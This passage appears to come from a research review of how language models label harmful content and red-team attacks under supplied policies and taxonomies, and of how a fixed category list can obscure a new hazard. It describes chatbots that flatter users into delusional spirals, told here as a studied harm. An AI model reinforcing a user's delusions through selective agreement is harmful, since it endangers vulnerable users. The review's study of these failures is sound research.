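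Suppose the text "Women are terrible drivers" is paired with two invented policies. The first forbids negative stereotypes about people because of their sex, so the correct answer is 1. The second forbids only calls for violence against listed groups, so the correct answer is 0. A model that doesn't use the policy will give the same answer both times and get one wrong, however well it recognises sexism in general.

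Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote a moderate policy for each of seven harm areas, then four versions of it ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made three to five small changes to each version, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups, which gave those areas 15 to 25 policies each. They used the policies to fine-tune Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

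Most of the labels came from a language model. A moderation tool running on GPT-4 labelled each text twice, once under the policy and once under a paraphrase of it by Claude 3 Opus. People reviewed the texts on which the two labels differed and revised the policy until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. This catches ambiguous wording, but if GPT-4 applied a notion of hate speech from its training under both versions, the labels would match and nobody would review them. A method for removing fixed ideas of harm could therefore pass on some of OpenAI's ideas of harm.

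On hate speech, CoPE's F1 was 0.91, against 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Llama Guard 3. On sexual content, the figures were 0.89, 0.82 and 0.60. CoPE and GPT-4o tied at 0.88 on self-harm. These results come from Zentropi's own test sets, as do those on toxicity and harassment. The only outside test was Ethos, a public hate speech dataset, where CoPE and GPT-4o tied at 0.84 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.83. The paper gives no scores for two of the seven areas, violent threats and drug sales. Its claim that CoPE matches or beats "frontier models" is based only on a comparison with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

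The data support the claim that CoPE is good at applying policies like those it was trained on. Chakrabarti and colleagues go further and say the results confirm that their training teaches the model to really interpret policies. But the policies they set aside for testing were variations of the same kind as the training policies. They also did not report how Gemma 2 performs without the training, or with the same amount of training on policies that do not contradict each other, so the contradictions may not explain the results.

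GPT-4o's scores do give slight evidence that it keeps its own harm categories when the policy changes. On harassment, it never flagged a text wrongly but found only 17 per cent of the violations. On toxicity, which the paper defines narrowly as incivility towards others in the conversation, it found 89 per cent, but about a third of its flags were wrong. General caution would not explain both results, but fixed ideas of harassment and toxicity would, if the first was narrower than Zentropi's policies and the second broader. Faults in Zentropi's labels could also produce the same numbers. A better test would count how often GPT-4o changes its answer about a text when the policy changes, but the published tables do not separate the results by policy.

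### Noticing harm and naming its kind

In most of these experiments, the score depends on whether a model flags harmful text. A model can flag harmful text reliably and still put it in the wrong category. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave models texts and a taxonomy, and scored separately whether the model correctly judged the text safe or unsafe and whether it chose the right category.

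Li and colleagues were also testing their own training method. For each text, the prompt lists a sample of categories from one of 19 taxonomies, sometimes with an extra category called "others". The model writes some reasoning, a verdict and a category, and receives the reward

R = R_f × (α₁R_s + α₂R_c).

R_s is 1 for a correct verdict and R_c is 1 for a correct category; each is otherwise 0. R_f is 1 for an answer in the required format, 0.5 if it is too long and 0 if it breaks the format. The weights α₁ and α₂ add up to 1. The baseline is RSafe, an earlier method that keeps one fixed list of policies in the prompt and rewards only the verdict. The table shows average accuracy on four test sets whose taxonomies were not used to train GSPR.

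| Model | Taxonomy during safety training | Correct verdict | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | One, fixed | 91.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model | No added classifier training | 92.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after RSafe training | One, fixed | 91.8% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after GSPR training, reward for verdicts only | Many, varied | 93.0% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after full GSPR training | Many, varied | 93.1% | 79.9% |

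The categories differ enormously, although the verdicts are nearly the same. Llama Guard's 6 per cent is the least informative figure, because Li and colleagues found that the model could answer only in its own fixed format. It failed even on harmless texts, where the right category was "not applicable". This result shows that Llama Guard does not adopt a new list of categories, but not that it would sort the texts badly.

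The Qwen3-8B rows come closer to the comparison needed to test whether labelling models impose their developer's taxonomy, because they show one model before and after training on a fixed taxonomy. RSafe training left its verdicts almost unchanged but cut its category accuracy from 76.5 to 18.5 per cent. Training with varied lists and the same kind of reward lowered category accuracy by only about four points, so the fixed list appears to be the cause. However, the low score may partly reflect a mismatch between the test's categories and the list in RSafe's own prompt. The experiment's training was also far more concentrated on categories than the safety training a general-purpose model is likely to get from its developer.

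General-purpose models are also better at recognising unsafe text than at categorising it. On HEx-PHI, a test set that contains only harmful requests, Qwen3-8B recognised 97.6 per cent as unsafe and put 42.1 per cent in the right category. The first figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that called everything unsafe would score 100. On four other test sets, GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 83.4 per cent for safe-or-unsafe verdicts and 53.5 per cent for categories, while the older GPT-5 averaged 84.8 and 75.4 per cent. Some of the category errors are surely disputable, because one text can fit two categories. Still, the decline from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Terra suggests that a newer model is not necessarily better at using somebody else's categories.

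How can a model notice a harm that it puts in the wrong category? Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, describe a system in which the mechanism is visible. It stores each policy outside the main model's weights as a small set of directions in a vector space, and turns each exchange between a user and a chatbot into a vector z of length 1. The match between the exchange and policy p is

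e_p = |U_pᵀz|²,

where the columns of U_p are the policy's directions. The match is 1 if z lies entirely within those directions and 0 if it is at right angles to all of them. The safe-or-unsafe verdict uses a summary of all the matches that ignores which policy each one belongs to. The system then attributes the harm to the policies with the highest matches.

Suppose a hazard is missing from the list, and its match with some exchange would have been e* had it been listed. Let δ be the largest difference, over all possible exchanges, between the match its directions would give and the match given by those of the nearest listed policy. Then the nearest policy's match is at least e* − δ. With e* = 0.9 and δ = 0.3, it is at least 0.6, which may be enough for an "unsafe" verdict. If so, the system flags the unlisted hazard because it resembles a listed one, and reports it under the listed one's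 name. For example, a chatbot that speaks as a user's dead mother might trigger a policy on impersonation.

This is only an illustration, because general-purpose models do not store policies so neatly. But it explains why a model that detects harmful texts well may still name clusters of them badly. By the time a labelling model sees a cluster of red-team attacks, somebody has already identified the texts as attacks, and often as successful ones. The model only has to name the kind of harm, and these models make more mistakes in naming harm than in detecting it.

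## Do models follow the definitions they are given?

Analysts who want a labelling model to use particular categories normally define them in the prompt. High accuracy does not show that the model applied those definitions. If the prompt defines "fraud" in roughly the usual way, a model that ignores the definition will mostly give the same answers as one that uses it. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to define a category in a way that differs from the word's usual meaning.

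The most direct experiments of this kind use political texts, which researchers have long sorted with codebooks (documents that define the categories for annotators). In these experiments, a model labels one text at a time from a closed list, so the results are only weak evidence about open-ended naming.

### Ordinary words and defined terms

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) distinguishes between a background concept and a systematised one. The background concept is the broad idea that a word such as "protest" brings to mind, and the systematised concept is a particular project's definition of the word. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, but CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, leaves them out of its protest category. A model with one fixed idea of a protest will mislabel these rallies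 for one project or the other.

Halterman and Keith collected texts with human labels from three projects: news reports of American protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. They devised seven tests and ran them on the Pakistan texts, mostly with small models that anyone can download. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two they studied most, did well on the easy tests, such as matching a definition copied verbatim from the codebook to its label. The models did worse when the researchers swapped the labels around or replaced them with meaningless ones such as LABEL_1, so the labels' ordinary meanings had evidently helped them.

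In one test, the researchers added a note with an arbitrary rule that a category does not apply if the text mentions an elephant. They also added a remark about elephants to the text. To pass, a model had to answer correctly with and without the note, and with and without the remark. Both models did badly. The ordinary meaning of a category like "riot" has nothing to do with elephants, so some of these failures probably come from a general difficulty with applying exceptions in a long prompt.

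The mistakes Halterman and Keith read by hand were also of more than one kind. Mistral-7B put a sentence about education funding under "welfare", although the codebook entry for welfare excludes education. It seems to have used a background concept of welfare instead of the codebook's definition. It also labelled a news report "rally" although the report fitted the definition of a demonstration. The word "rally" appeared in the report's first sentence, so the model may simply have copied it.

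### Attaching definitions to different labels

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same three collections to measure definition adherence, which is how often a model's label follows the definition in its prompt when the definition conflicts with the label's usual meaning. They left the definitions unchanged but attached each one to a different label.

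For example, the Pakistan codebook defines a riot as "a violent clash between two or more sizeable groups", or a single crowd that turns violent. One report describes five student activists who suffered bullet wounds in a clash with a rival student group. Suppose the altered codebook attaches the riot definition to the label "assassination". If the model answers "assassination", it has followed the definition. If it answers "riot", it has kept the original mapping. "Terrorism" would match neither, and an answer that names no label on the list is invalid. The measure is

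definition adherence = (texts that get the label now attached to their category's definition) / (all texts).

Mishra and colleagues ran ten such rearrangements on 1,000 texts from each collection. Mistral-7B's answers divided as follows, on average:

| Texts | Labels to choose from | Matched the supplied definition | Matched the original meaning | Matched neither | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
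| Protests | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

Models follow the definitions they are given about as often as they would by guessing at random, which is 12.5 per cent of the time with eight labels, 8.3 per cent with 12 and 2 per cent with 49.

The protest result may be the weakest evidence, although it looks the most striking. According to Halterman and Keith, a model that always chose the most common protest label would have an F1 of 0.51, which implies that this label covers about 65 per cent of the texts. A model that overused this label's name would therefore often agree with the original mapping without matching texts to meanings. The manifestos are better evidence because their most common label probably covers fewer than one sentence in five, and Mistral-7B still kept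 the original mapping for 30 per cent.

On the Pakistan texts, the altered codebook mainly caused confusion. Mistral-7B's F1 was about 0.55 with each definition under its own label. After the definitions were rearranged, only a third of its answers matched either mapping, so it cannot have ignored the definitions. One likely reason for the confusion is that Mishra and colleagues moved the entries without rewording them. The riot entry in Halterman and Keith's version begins "A riot is", so putting it under the label "assassination" would make the prompt contradict itself, which might also make a careful human annotator hesitate.

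A larger model did not solve the problem. Mishra and colleagues tried Llama-3.3-70B on 200 texts per collection with a single rearrangement. It followed the supplied definition for 24.5 per cent of texts in both the protest and Pakistan collections, and kept the original meaning for 57 and 45 per cent respectively. On the manifestos, it kept the original meaning for 49.5 per cent and never followed the supplied definition.

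### More training on the original labels

Halterman and Keith suggested further training as a remedy for poor results. When they trained Mistral-7B on human-labelled Pakistan texts, with the codebook in the prompt, its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82. The model could have learned to use the codebook, or only which labels go with which texts.

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each collection, then repeated their rearrangements. Agreement with the original mapping rose in all six cases, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points. Definition adherence fell for both models on the protest texts, rose by two points for Llama on the manifestos, and did not change reliably in the other three cases. F1 with the unaltered codebook rose in all six, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown only improvement.

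This makes it more plausible that training on a developer's rules could leave categories that are hard to displace with a prompt. The comparison is limited, though, because the fine-tuning rewarded the models for writing particular labels, which most safety training does not do. Varying the policy from one training example to the next, as Zentropi did with CoPE, might also have the opposite effect.

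### Worked examples outweigh definitions

Many prompts contain worked examples as well as definitions. Mishra and colleagues gave the models 8 to 20 labelled texts, chosen for their similarity to the text to be labelled, and then made the examples conflict with the definitions. This time they swapped only two labels in each collection: "protest" with "rally", "assassination" with "terrorism", and support for welfare with support for environmental protection.

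The table gives weighted F1, the average of the categories' F1 scores weighted by category size. In the two columns with swaps, an answer counts as correct if it follows the swapped definitions.

| Texts and model | Only definitions swapped | Definitions and examples swapped | Nothing swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests, Mistral-7B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Protests, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
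| Pakistan, Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Pakistan, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Manifestos, Mistral-7B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Manifestos, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Once the examples agreed with the new definitions, both models used the swapped labels nearly as well as the original ones. They can therefore use a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense if they see it done. (The manifesto scores move less because the two swapped labels cover only about 18 per cent of the sentences.)

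The examples could also override a correct codebook. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the labels on the Pakistan examples but left the definitions unchanged, 79 per cent of Llama-3.3-70B's "assassination" and "terrorism" answers changed to the other label. On the manifestos only 9 per cent changed, so models do sometimes follow the definitions over the examples.

Llama-3.3-70B also followed definitions better when the prompt contained no examples. It scored 0.55 with the two Pakistan definitions swapped, compared with 0.71 with the codebook intact. About half the texts belonged to the swapped categories, and a model that ignored the swap would have got most of those wrong, so Llama must have followed the new definitions fairly often. Its adherence was much lower when every label moved at once, which may be partly because that change was so severe.

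Much of the benefit of similar examples does not require a language model. Giving each text the most common label among the similar examples retrieved for it produced 74 to 93 per cent of Mistral-7B's improvement on the manifesto and Pakistan texts. Similar examples can also mislead a model. The Welsh party Plaid Cymru wrote that everyone should benefit as the economy improves, and the human label for this sentence was "market regulation". Mistral-7B instead chose the label of the most similar example in its prompt, which was for economic growth.

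Sample names in a cluster-naming prompt could have the same effect, although none of these studies tested this. If so, any company's model would give a cluster of attacks about a new hazard the name of the most similar older hazard.

### Fuller codebooks and the order of entries

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether longer definitions help when models misapply short ones, using reports of political events and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The codebook draws fine distinctions. Announcing a hunger strike against the security forces is coded as "threatens", staging one as "protests", and ending one after negotiations as "yields".

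The metric was macro-F1, the plain average of each category's F1, so rare categories count as much as common ones. With only the 15 label names in the prompt, the models averaged 0.457. Short definitions raised the average to 0.574, and examples and rules for borderline cases raised it to 0.633. All four models scored highest with this fuller codebook.

He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries without changing their wording. On a subset of 312 texts, 21.2 per cent of the answers changed. Accuracy hardly moved (0.619 before and 0.625 after), so the models gained about as many correct answers as they lost. Such errors may partly cancel out for a researcher who counts thousands of protests, but they would not for a single cluster, because one changed answer would rename every attack in it. An analyst who names clusters from a closed list could run the prompt with the list in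 two orders and read the clusters whose names differ.

The same study also replaced the real label names with meaningless ones like LABEL_1. Given short definitions of these labels, the models scored a weighted F1 of 0.566, not far below their accuracy of 0.612 with the real names, though the two measures are not quite comparable. Given labelled examples but no definitions, they scored only 0.152. The models could evidently use definitions when the label names had no ordinary meaning that conflicted with them.

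When He and colleagues reassigned the real names to different definitions, the score fell to 0.105 with the short codebook and 0.081 with the fuller one. In the hunger-strike case, the correct answer became "mobilise", a word that normally refers to troops. But some original names remained in the instructions and definitions, and the sample answers still used the original labels. The researchers accept that they therefore cannot separate the effect of familiar meanings from that of contradictory instructions. The same limitation probably applies to Mishra and colleagues' full rearrangement.

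### From protests to harm labels

An analyst would not swap definitions so that "assassination" means a riot. An analyst is more likely to move a boundary, for instance by deciding that "harassment" should include a single insulting message, or to add a category for a hazard that has no established name. Mishra and colleagues concede that their test measures whether a model accepts a new pairing of labels and definitions, not whether it can learn a new boundary.

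Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested where models draw the boundaries of harm labels. They had nine models judge comments from five datasets that define toxic or hateful speech differently, and sometimes supplied the definition from the wrong dataset. Narrow definitions, which require an attack on somebody's race, religion or similar trait, made the models flag too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Broad definitions made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. The models therefore moved their boundaries toward whatever definition they received, even a wrong one. They reported about the same confidence whether the definition was right or wrong, so an analyst cannot use a model's confidence to tell whether a definition suits the task.

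Models were harder to steer once they had made a wrong judgement. Casanova and colleagues first asked for a judgement with only the name of the concept, then added definitions or examples. The additions corrected 34.8 per cent of the initial errors. The correction rate was lowest, at 20.8 per cent, for errors made with over 90 per cent confidence. It did not rise consistently with model size, and was 37.5 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 27.8 per cent for Qwen-2.5-72B and 38.1 per cent for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.

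The 34.8 per cent figure probably overstates how rigid the models are. Some of the "errors" must be comments with doubtful human labels, and a model that applied the definition correctly would get no credit for those. The average also appears to include some prompts with wrong definitions, because the number of cases behind it implies eight altered prompts per comment, and only five offered correct definitions or examples.

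Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain what makes content toxic, and measured how closely the explanation resembled each dataset's definition. After they adjusted for differences between datasets, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 0.62). The correlation was 0.53 when the prompt included the correct definition and four examples. A model's own idea of toxicity therefore still seems to matter after it has been given a different definition. Mittal found that models describe their refusals badly, but their descriptions of a concept apparently contain some useful information.

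*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-4 on posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. It scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than chance. GPT-4 scored 0.33 with no definitions and 0.31 with plainly incorrect ones, so it seems to have largely ignored the bad definitions and used the concept of hate speech it had already learned. With correct definitions, it scored 0.36 in one part of the study and 0.44 in another. When the researchers defined "contradiction" in a logic task to mean that the second sentence must be true, GPT-4 declined to answer, which an analyst would notice more easily than a wrong label.

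GPT-4 is now old, and the evidence on stronger models is less direct. In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) used the four best models on LiveBench, a public leaderboard, to code 263 comments by people who had examined software for vulnerabilities. One of the nine codes, for example, recorded whether a comment mentioned a possible exploit. Adding descriptions of the codes was the only change to the prompt that markedly improved the models' coding. The gains varied between codes, and the models still could not reliably replace a human annotator. Definitions clearly affected these models, but the correct descriptions did not conflict with the codes' names, so the study does not test what happens when the two disagree.

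The closest evidence on current models and harm comes from Majumdar and colleagues. The general-purpose models they tested flagged about half as many posts when the prompt included Bluesky's detailed rules. No published swap experiment appears to cover a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. Such models might well follow even a perverse definition more faithfully than Mistral-7B did, so it would be a mistake to apply Mistral-7B's percentages to them.

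Like Llama Guard, other safety classifiers seem not to follow new definitions reliably. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of models that screen images, found that existing models often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow a changed policy. *LPG* (2026) warns that classifiers which reason freely before a verdict tend to process the policy only superficially and rely on what they learned in safety training. Both papers present a new model as the solution, which gives them some reason to stress the faults of the old ones.

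Careful rewording can also work, and it is much closer to an analyst's real task than a swap is. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes revisions to the Pakistan codebook, including a new entry for "other" and a change to keep texts that belonged elsewhere out of "assassination". Even with anonymous labels, F1 rose more for "other" than for any other category, so the new wording must have helped. Results also improved for guerrilla attacks, an entry that nobody had edited, presumably because the model compares the entries with one another.

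### Where the learned meanings come from

Even allowing for these objections, a label's ordinary meaning affects a model's answers when the prompt defines the label differently, and training on fixed labels can strengthen that effect even as accuracy improves. Models do respond to definitions, especially when the label is meaningless or the definition changes its usual meaning only modestly. An analyst can therefore give categories neutral codes in the prompt and restore their names afterwards.

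None of this shows that the meanings come from a developer. Mistral-7B presumably learned the word "rally" from ordinary text rather than a usage policy, and that was enough to interfere with a new definition. The meanings of "hate speech" and "toxic" could persist for the same reason. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which stage of training fixed their models' concepts, because all nine models had already gone through instruction training.

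Ordinary usage and a developer's policy can support different labels. In everyday speech, a chatbot that speaks as a user's dead mother is impersonating her, but Google's policy covers only deceptive impersonation. Terms like "impersonation" would make a better test than "rally", because a Google model that had absorbed the policy should avoid that label for the cluster, while one that relied on ordinary usage should choose it.

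Wrong labels can also come from incomplete definitions. In a follow-up, *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), Halterman and Keith separate errors in applying a definition from errors caused by an incomplete one. A more accurate model makes fewer errors of the first kind but cannot fix the second, since even an expert who follows an incomplete codebook exactly will produce wrong labels. If the list has no category for emotional dependence on a chatbot, a model that applies every definition correctly still has no suitable label for the forty attacks about dead mothers.

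## What a fixed list does to an unfamiliar hazard

When an attack fits no specific category on a closed list, the labelling model still has to assign a label. It can use the nearest category, which is a forced fit, or the residual category, if the list has one. The attacks about dead mothers might be labelled "impersonation" or "other". A forced fit gives an analyst no reason to look at the attacks again. "Other" at least shows that they didn't fit, but the analyst then has to find the new hazard among everything else with that label.

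### Where the leftovers go

In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems from causes of death to race under apartheid, Bowker and Star (1999) write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this inescapable and not necessarily bad. An entry for self-harm, for example, directs attention to injuries and away from a user who is unhurt but has stopped sleeping because a chatbot agreed that the neighbours were spying on him.

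Residual categories are very common. One of the two researchers found seven on a single computer desktop, including "misc." and "misc. correspondence". The items in such a folder may have nothing in common, so we can infer little about its contents from its size.

A residual category can also fill up with familiar material. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report their moderation decisions under fixed categories. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) used language models to match those categories to passages in the terms and conditions of 31 platforms. "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" accounted for 21.4 per cent of all assignments and was the only category that appeared on every platform. Its subcategories include familiar hazards such as nudity and adult sexual material. The classifier was also imprecise with this category. When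 the study's one human annotator did not confirm an "other" label, the annotator usually chose a more specific category. Anyone looking for a new hazard under this heading would have to sort through many rules about familiar ones.

### Forcing categories onto data

Sociologists have argued for decades about forcing data into ready-made categories. In 1967 Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss proposed grounded theory, a method in which researchers let categories emerge from their interviews and field notes instead of starting with a theory to test. They advised researchers to ignore the existing literature on their subject. In 1992 Glaser accused Strauss and a later collaborator, Juliet Corbin, of betraying the method. Strauss and Corbin had given researchers a scheme of conditions, strategies and consequences, and Glaser thought this forced categories on the data.

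Kelle (2005), in *"Emergence" vs. "Forcing" of Empirical Data?*, considers the accusation exaggerated because nobody can observe anything without some prior concepts. Beginners who try tend to be overwhelmed by their material. One group of junior researchers told Kelle that they had treated every word of their interviews as significant and ended up with more codes and memos than they could handle.

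Kelle thinks the danger depends on how specific the prior concepts are. Almost any human action has "consequences", so that concept excludes very little. Most entries in a harm taxonomy are much more specific. Calling a text "misinformation", for example, is a claim about what is wrong with it, and that claim can be false.

Kelle also borrows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's idea that discovery often starts with a surprising fact that existing knowledge cannot explain. Forcing an unfamiliar hazard into a listed category such as misinformation removes the surprise, because the analyst sees only a few more cases in that category than last month and has nothing to explain.

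### How readily models choose "none of the above"

If models always chose "other" when it was correct, forced fits would be rare and analysts would only need to read that category. In most experiments on this, researchers remove the right answer from exam questions and count how often a model picks a wrong one. The percentages do not transfer directly to cluster names, because an exam question has one provably right answer, whereas a harm category can partly fit an attack.

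Older models did badly when the correct answer was "None of the above". In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 28 models questions in which that option had replaced the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8 to 65.7 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90.1 to 60.3 per cent. Accuracy changed little when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option instead. It fell least in mathematics, and business ethics was among the worst affected subjects. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate a mathematical answer first and then see that it isn't listed, but has to weigh the options against each other in a subject like business ethics. Naming a harm is closer to business ethics than to mathematics in this respect.

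Even when a model can calculate an answer, it may still choose a wrong option from the list. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found that Gemma and Llama models sometimes kept reworking a sum until it matched a listed number, when they should have chosen "Something else".

Newer models make the same mistake less often. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 mathematics questions, told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and warned them of a penalty for wrong choices. Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose a wrong option 9.9 per cent of the time, GPT-5 11.6 per cent, Claude Sonnet 5 20.7 per cent and GPT-4.1-nano 52.2 per cent. Not knowing the answer explains only a little of this, since most models' rates were nearly as high on questions that the model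 had always answered correctly when the right option was there.

Changing the instructions reduced wrong answers, while changing the size of the penalty made little difference. On the questions it had consistently solved, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and 9.1 per cent when the prompt also included an instruction to abstain if no listed option was valid. By contrast, Majumdar and colleagues' prompt for Bluesky posts allowed "other-unsafe" only as a last resort.

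Printing the residual category among the options also seems to help. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on questions about long passages after removing two of every five correct answers. With "none of these" printed under each question, the models still answered between 10 and 56 per cent of the unanswerable questions. When the options for five questions were combined into one long list and "none" was permitted only in the instructions, the range was 17 to 100 per cent. The longer list may account for some of the difference, and the models ran with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Printing the option also led ten of the eleven models to reject more questions that did have an answer.

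Some models choose "other" largely because of a general tendency to do so, whether or not a listed option fits. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 questions from papers on the Arctic and gave eight current models the option to abstain. When the right answer was listed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained and its newer Astra model abstained 63 per cent of the time. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The questions are obscure, so a model that didn't know the answer had reason to abstain in both versions. Even so, if one labelling model puts 2 per cent of attacks under "other" and another puts 20 per cent, the difference may come from the models rather than the attacks.

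Whether a model chooses "none of the above" depends a great deal on how closely the wrong options resemble the case. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. When "none of the above" was correct and the other options were random, the models chose it at least 93 per cent of the time. They chose it in only 7 to 37 per cent of 153 human rights cases in which none of the ten listed articles of the European Convention had been violated.

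These cases are difficult for the separate reason that the model has to predict a legal judgement. But the models may also have picked the article each complaint was about. A complaint about an unfair trial resembles the article on fair trials even if the complaint fails. Similarly, new hazards often resemble something already on the list.

### A hazard that builds up over many turns

Chatbots that reinforce a user's delusions are a hazard that older lists did not anticipate. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes long conversations that leave people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. It reports that the Human Line Project, a group that collects such cases, has documented almost 300. By September 2025, researchers had a benchmark for the problem, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025). An audit of ChatGPT, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026),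 and another measure, *DelusionEval* (2026), followed within a year.

*The Psychogenic Machine* divides the development of a delusion into four phases over 12 turns. In the first three turns, the user asks for help with an everyday task and may mention feeling lonely. In turns four to six, the user voices delusional ideas and wants the chatbot to confirm them. In the last three turns, the user proposes to act on the delusion and asks for help, directly or indirectly.

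Few of these messages would break a usage policy by themselves. Usage policies mostly list prohibited uses of a model, such as writing malware, but in these conversations the user is often the one in danger. None of the 12 hazards on the MLCommons list covers a chatbot that encourages a delusion. The nearest are suicide and self-harm, if the user plans to hurt themselves, and specialised advice, if the user plans to stop taking medication. Google's 2024 policy also has a heading for misinformation.

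*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* uses a formal model to show that a chatbot can cause a delusional spiral without stating anything false, just by selecting the true facts that support the user's belief. "Misinformation" would describe such a conversation poorly, though the label is tempting because the user believes so many false things. "Self-harm" would suit only the conversations that end in self-harm, and it would leave out the chatbot's part in them.

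People find these conversations hard to judge too. One rater in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* at first took ChatGPT's elaborate language as a sign that it was reinforcing a delusion, but found on a closer reading that it was mostly repeating itself. Another noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged the user's false claims but often began with a phrase that seemed to validate them. A one-sentence summary of the conversation could easily leave out either detail, and a labelling model given only the summary could not recover it.

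### What the category counts would show

Suppose a team has 10,000 attacks, and a labelling model labels them one at a time from a closed list of categories. In 150 of them, the chatbot reinforces a delusion. The model puts 60 of these under misinformation, 45 under self-harm and 45 under "other".

| Category | Attacks of other kinds | Delusion attacks | Total | Share that are delusion attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
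| Misinformation | 1,140 | 60 | 1,200 | 5% |
| Self-harm | 855 | 45 | 900 | 5% |
| Other | 455 | 45 | 500 | 9% |

The new hazard makes the misinformation category about 5 per cent larger (60 / 1,140). An analyst comparing this batch with an earlier one would have little reason to notice the increase. If each batch were a random draw of 10,000 attacks, the difference between two counts of this size would have a standard error of about 45, so a rise of 60 would be unremarkable.

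Reading the attacks works better than counting them. A random sample of 20 transcripts from "other" has about a 25 per cent chance of containing three or more delusion attacks, and a sample of 50 has about an 85 per cent chance. A sample of 50 from "misinformation" would contain three or more a little under half the time. If the model had put all 150 delusion attacks under "other", they would make up a quarter of that category, and almost any reader would notice them.

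### When clustering comes first

In the invented example, the labelling model sorts attacks one at a time. Teams that cluster attacks before naming them are much better protected, because the clustering algorithm doesn't use the list. If the 150 delusion attacks form a cluster and the labelling model wrongly names it "misinformation", anyone who opens the cluster will still find 150 conversations of the same unfamiliar kind.

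This is the main reply to the worry about closed lists, and a good one. People would miss the hazard only if they read the names without the attacks, or if someone merged clusters because their names matched. In the invented example, merging would enlarge the misinformation cluster from 1,140 to 1,290 attacks and remove the separate delusion cluster. Something similar can happen when a model groups clusters under broader headings, as in Clio.

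*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) describes a system in which several language models build categories from a collection of texts. Before the system merges two proposed clusters, a model reads a few texts from each to confirm that they are the same kind of thing. Another model then tries to place unseen texts in the finished categories and scores each fit from 1, a forced guess, to 5, an obvious fit. It can also answer "none". The system flags any category with an average score below 3 for further investigation. These scores may still miss some forced fits, since Casanova and colleagues found that models were about as confident with a wrong definition as with the right one.

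The reply also assumes that the delusion attacks form a cluster. One user may believe in a secret theory of physics, another that the chatbot loves her, and a third that the police are reading his thoughts. If the summaries record the topic but not how the chatbot responded, the embedding model may place these conversations among ordinary ones about physics, romance and policing, in which case no change to the list could group them together.

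### Adding to the list

People can extend a list once they know what is missing. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate AI incidents on 13 kinds of harm, each on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". MIT based ten of these on an existing taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. MIT then added psychological harm, epistemic harm (presumably damage to people's grasp of what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A case of chatbot-fuelled delusion would now probably count as psychological harm, and perhaps also as epistemic harm.

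An incident can count under several kinds of harm, so the model doesn't have to choose between, say, psychological and physical harm. This removes one reason for putting an incident in a category that doesn't fit. But "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Unless one of the scales is a catch-all, an incident whose only harm is unlisted could therefore score "negligible" on all of them, just like an incident that hurt nobody. MIT also warns that the tracker does not capture diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. Adding a category would not fix that, because the tracker rates incidents individually.

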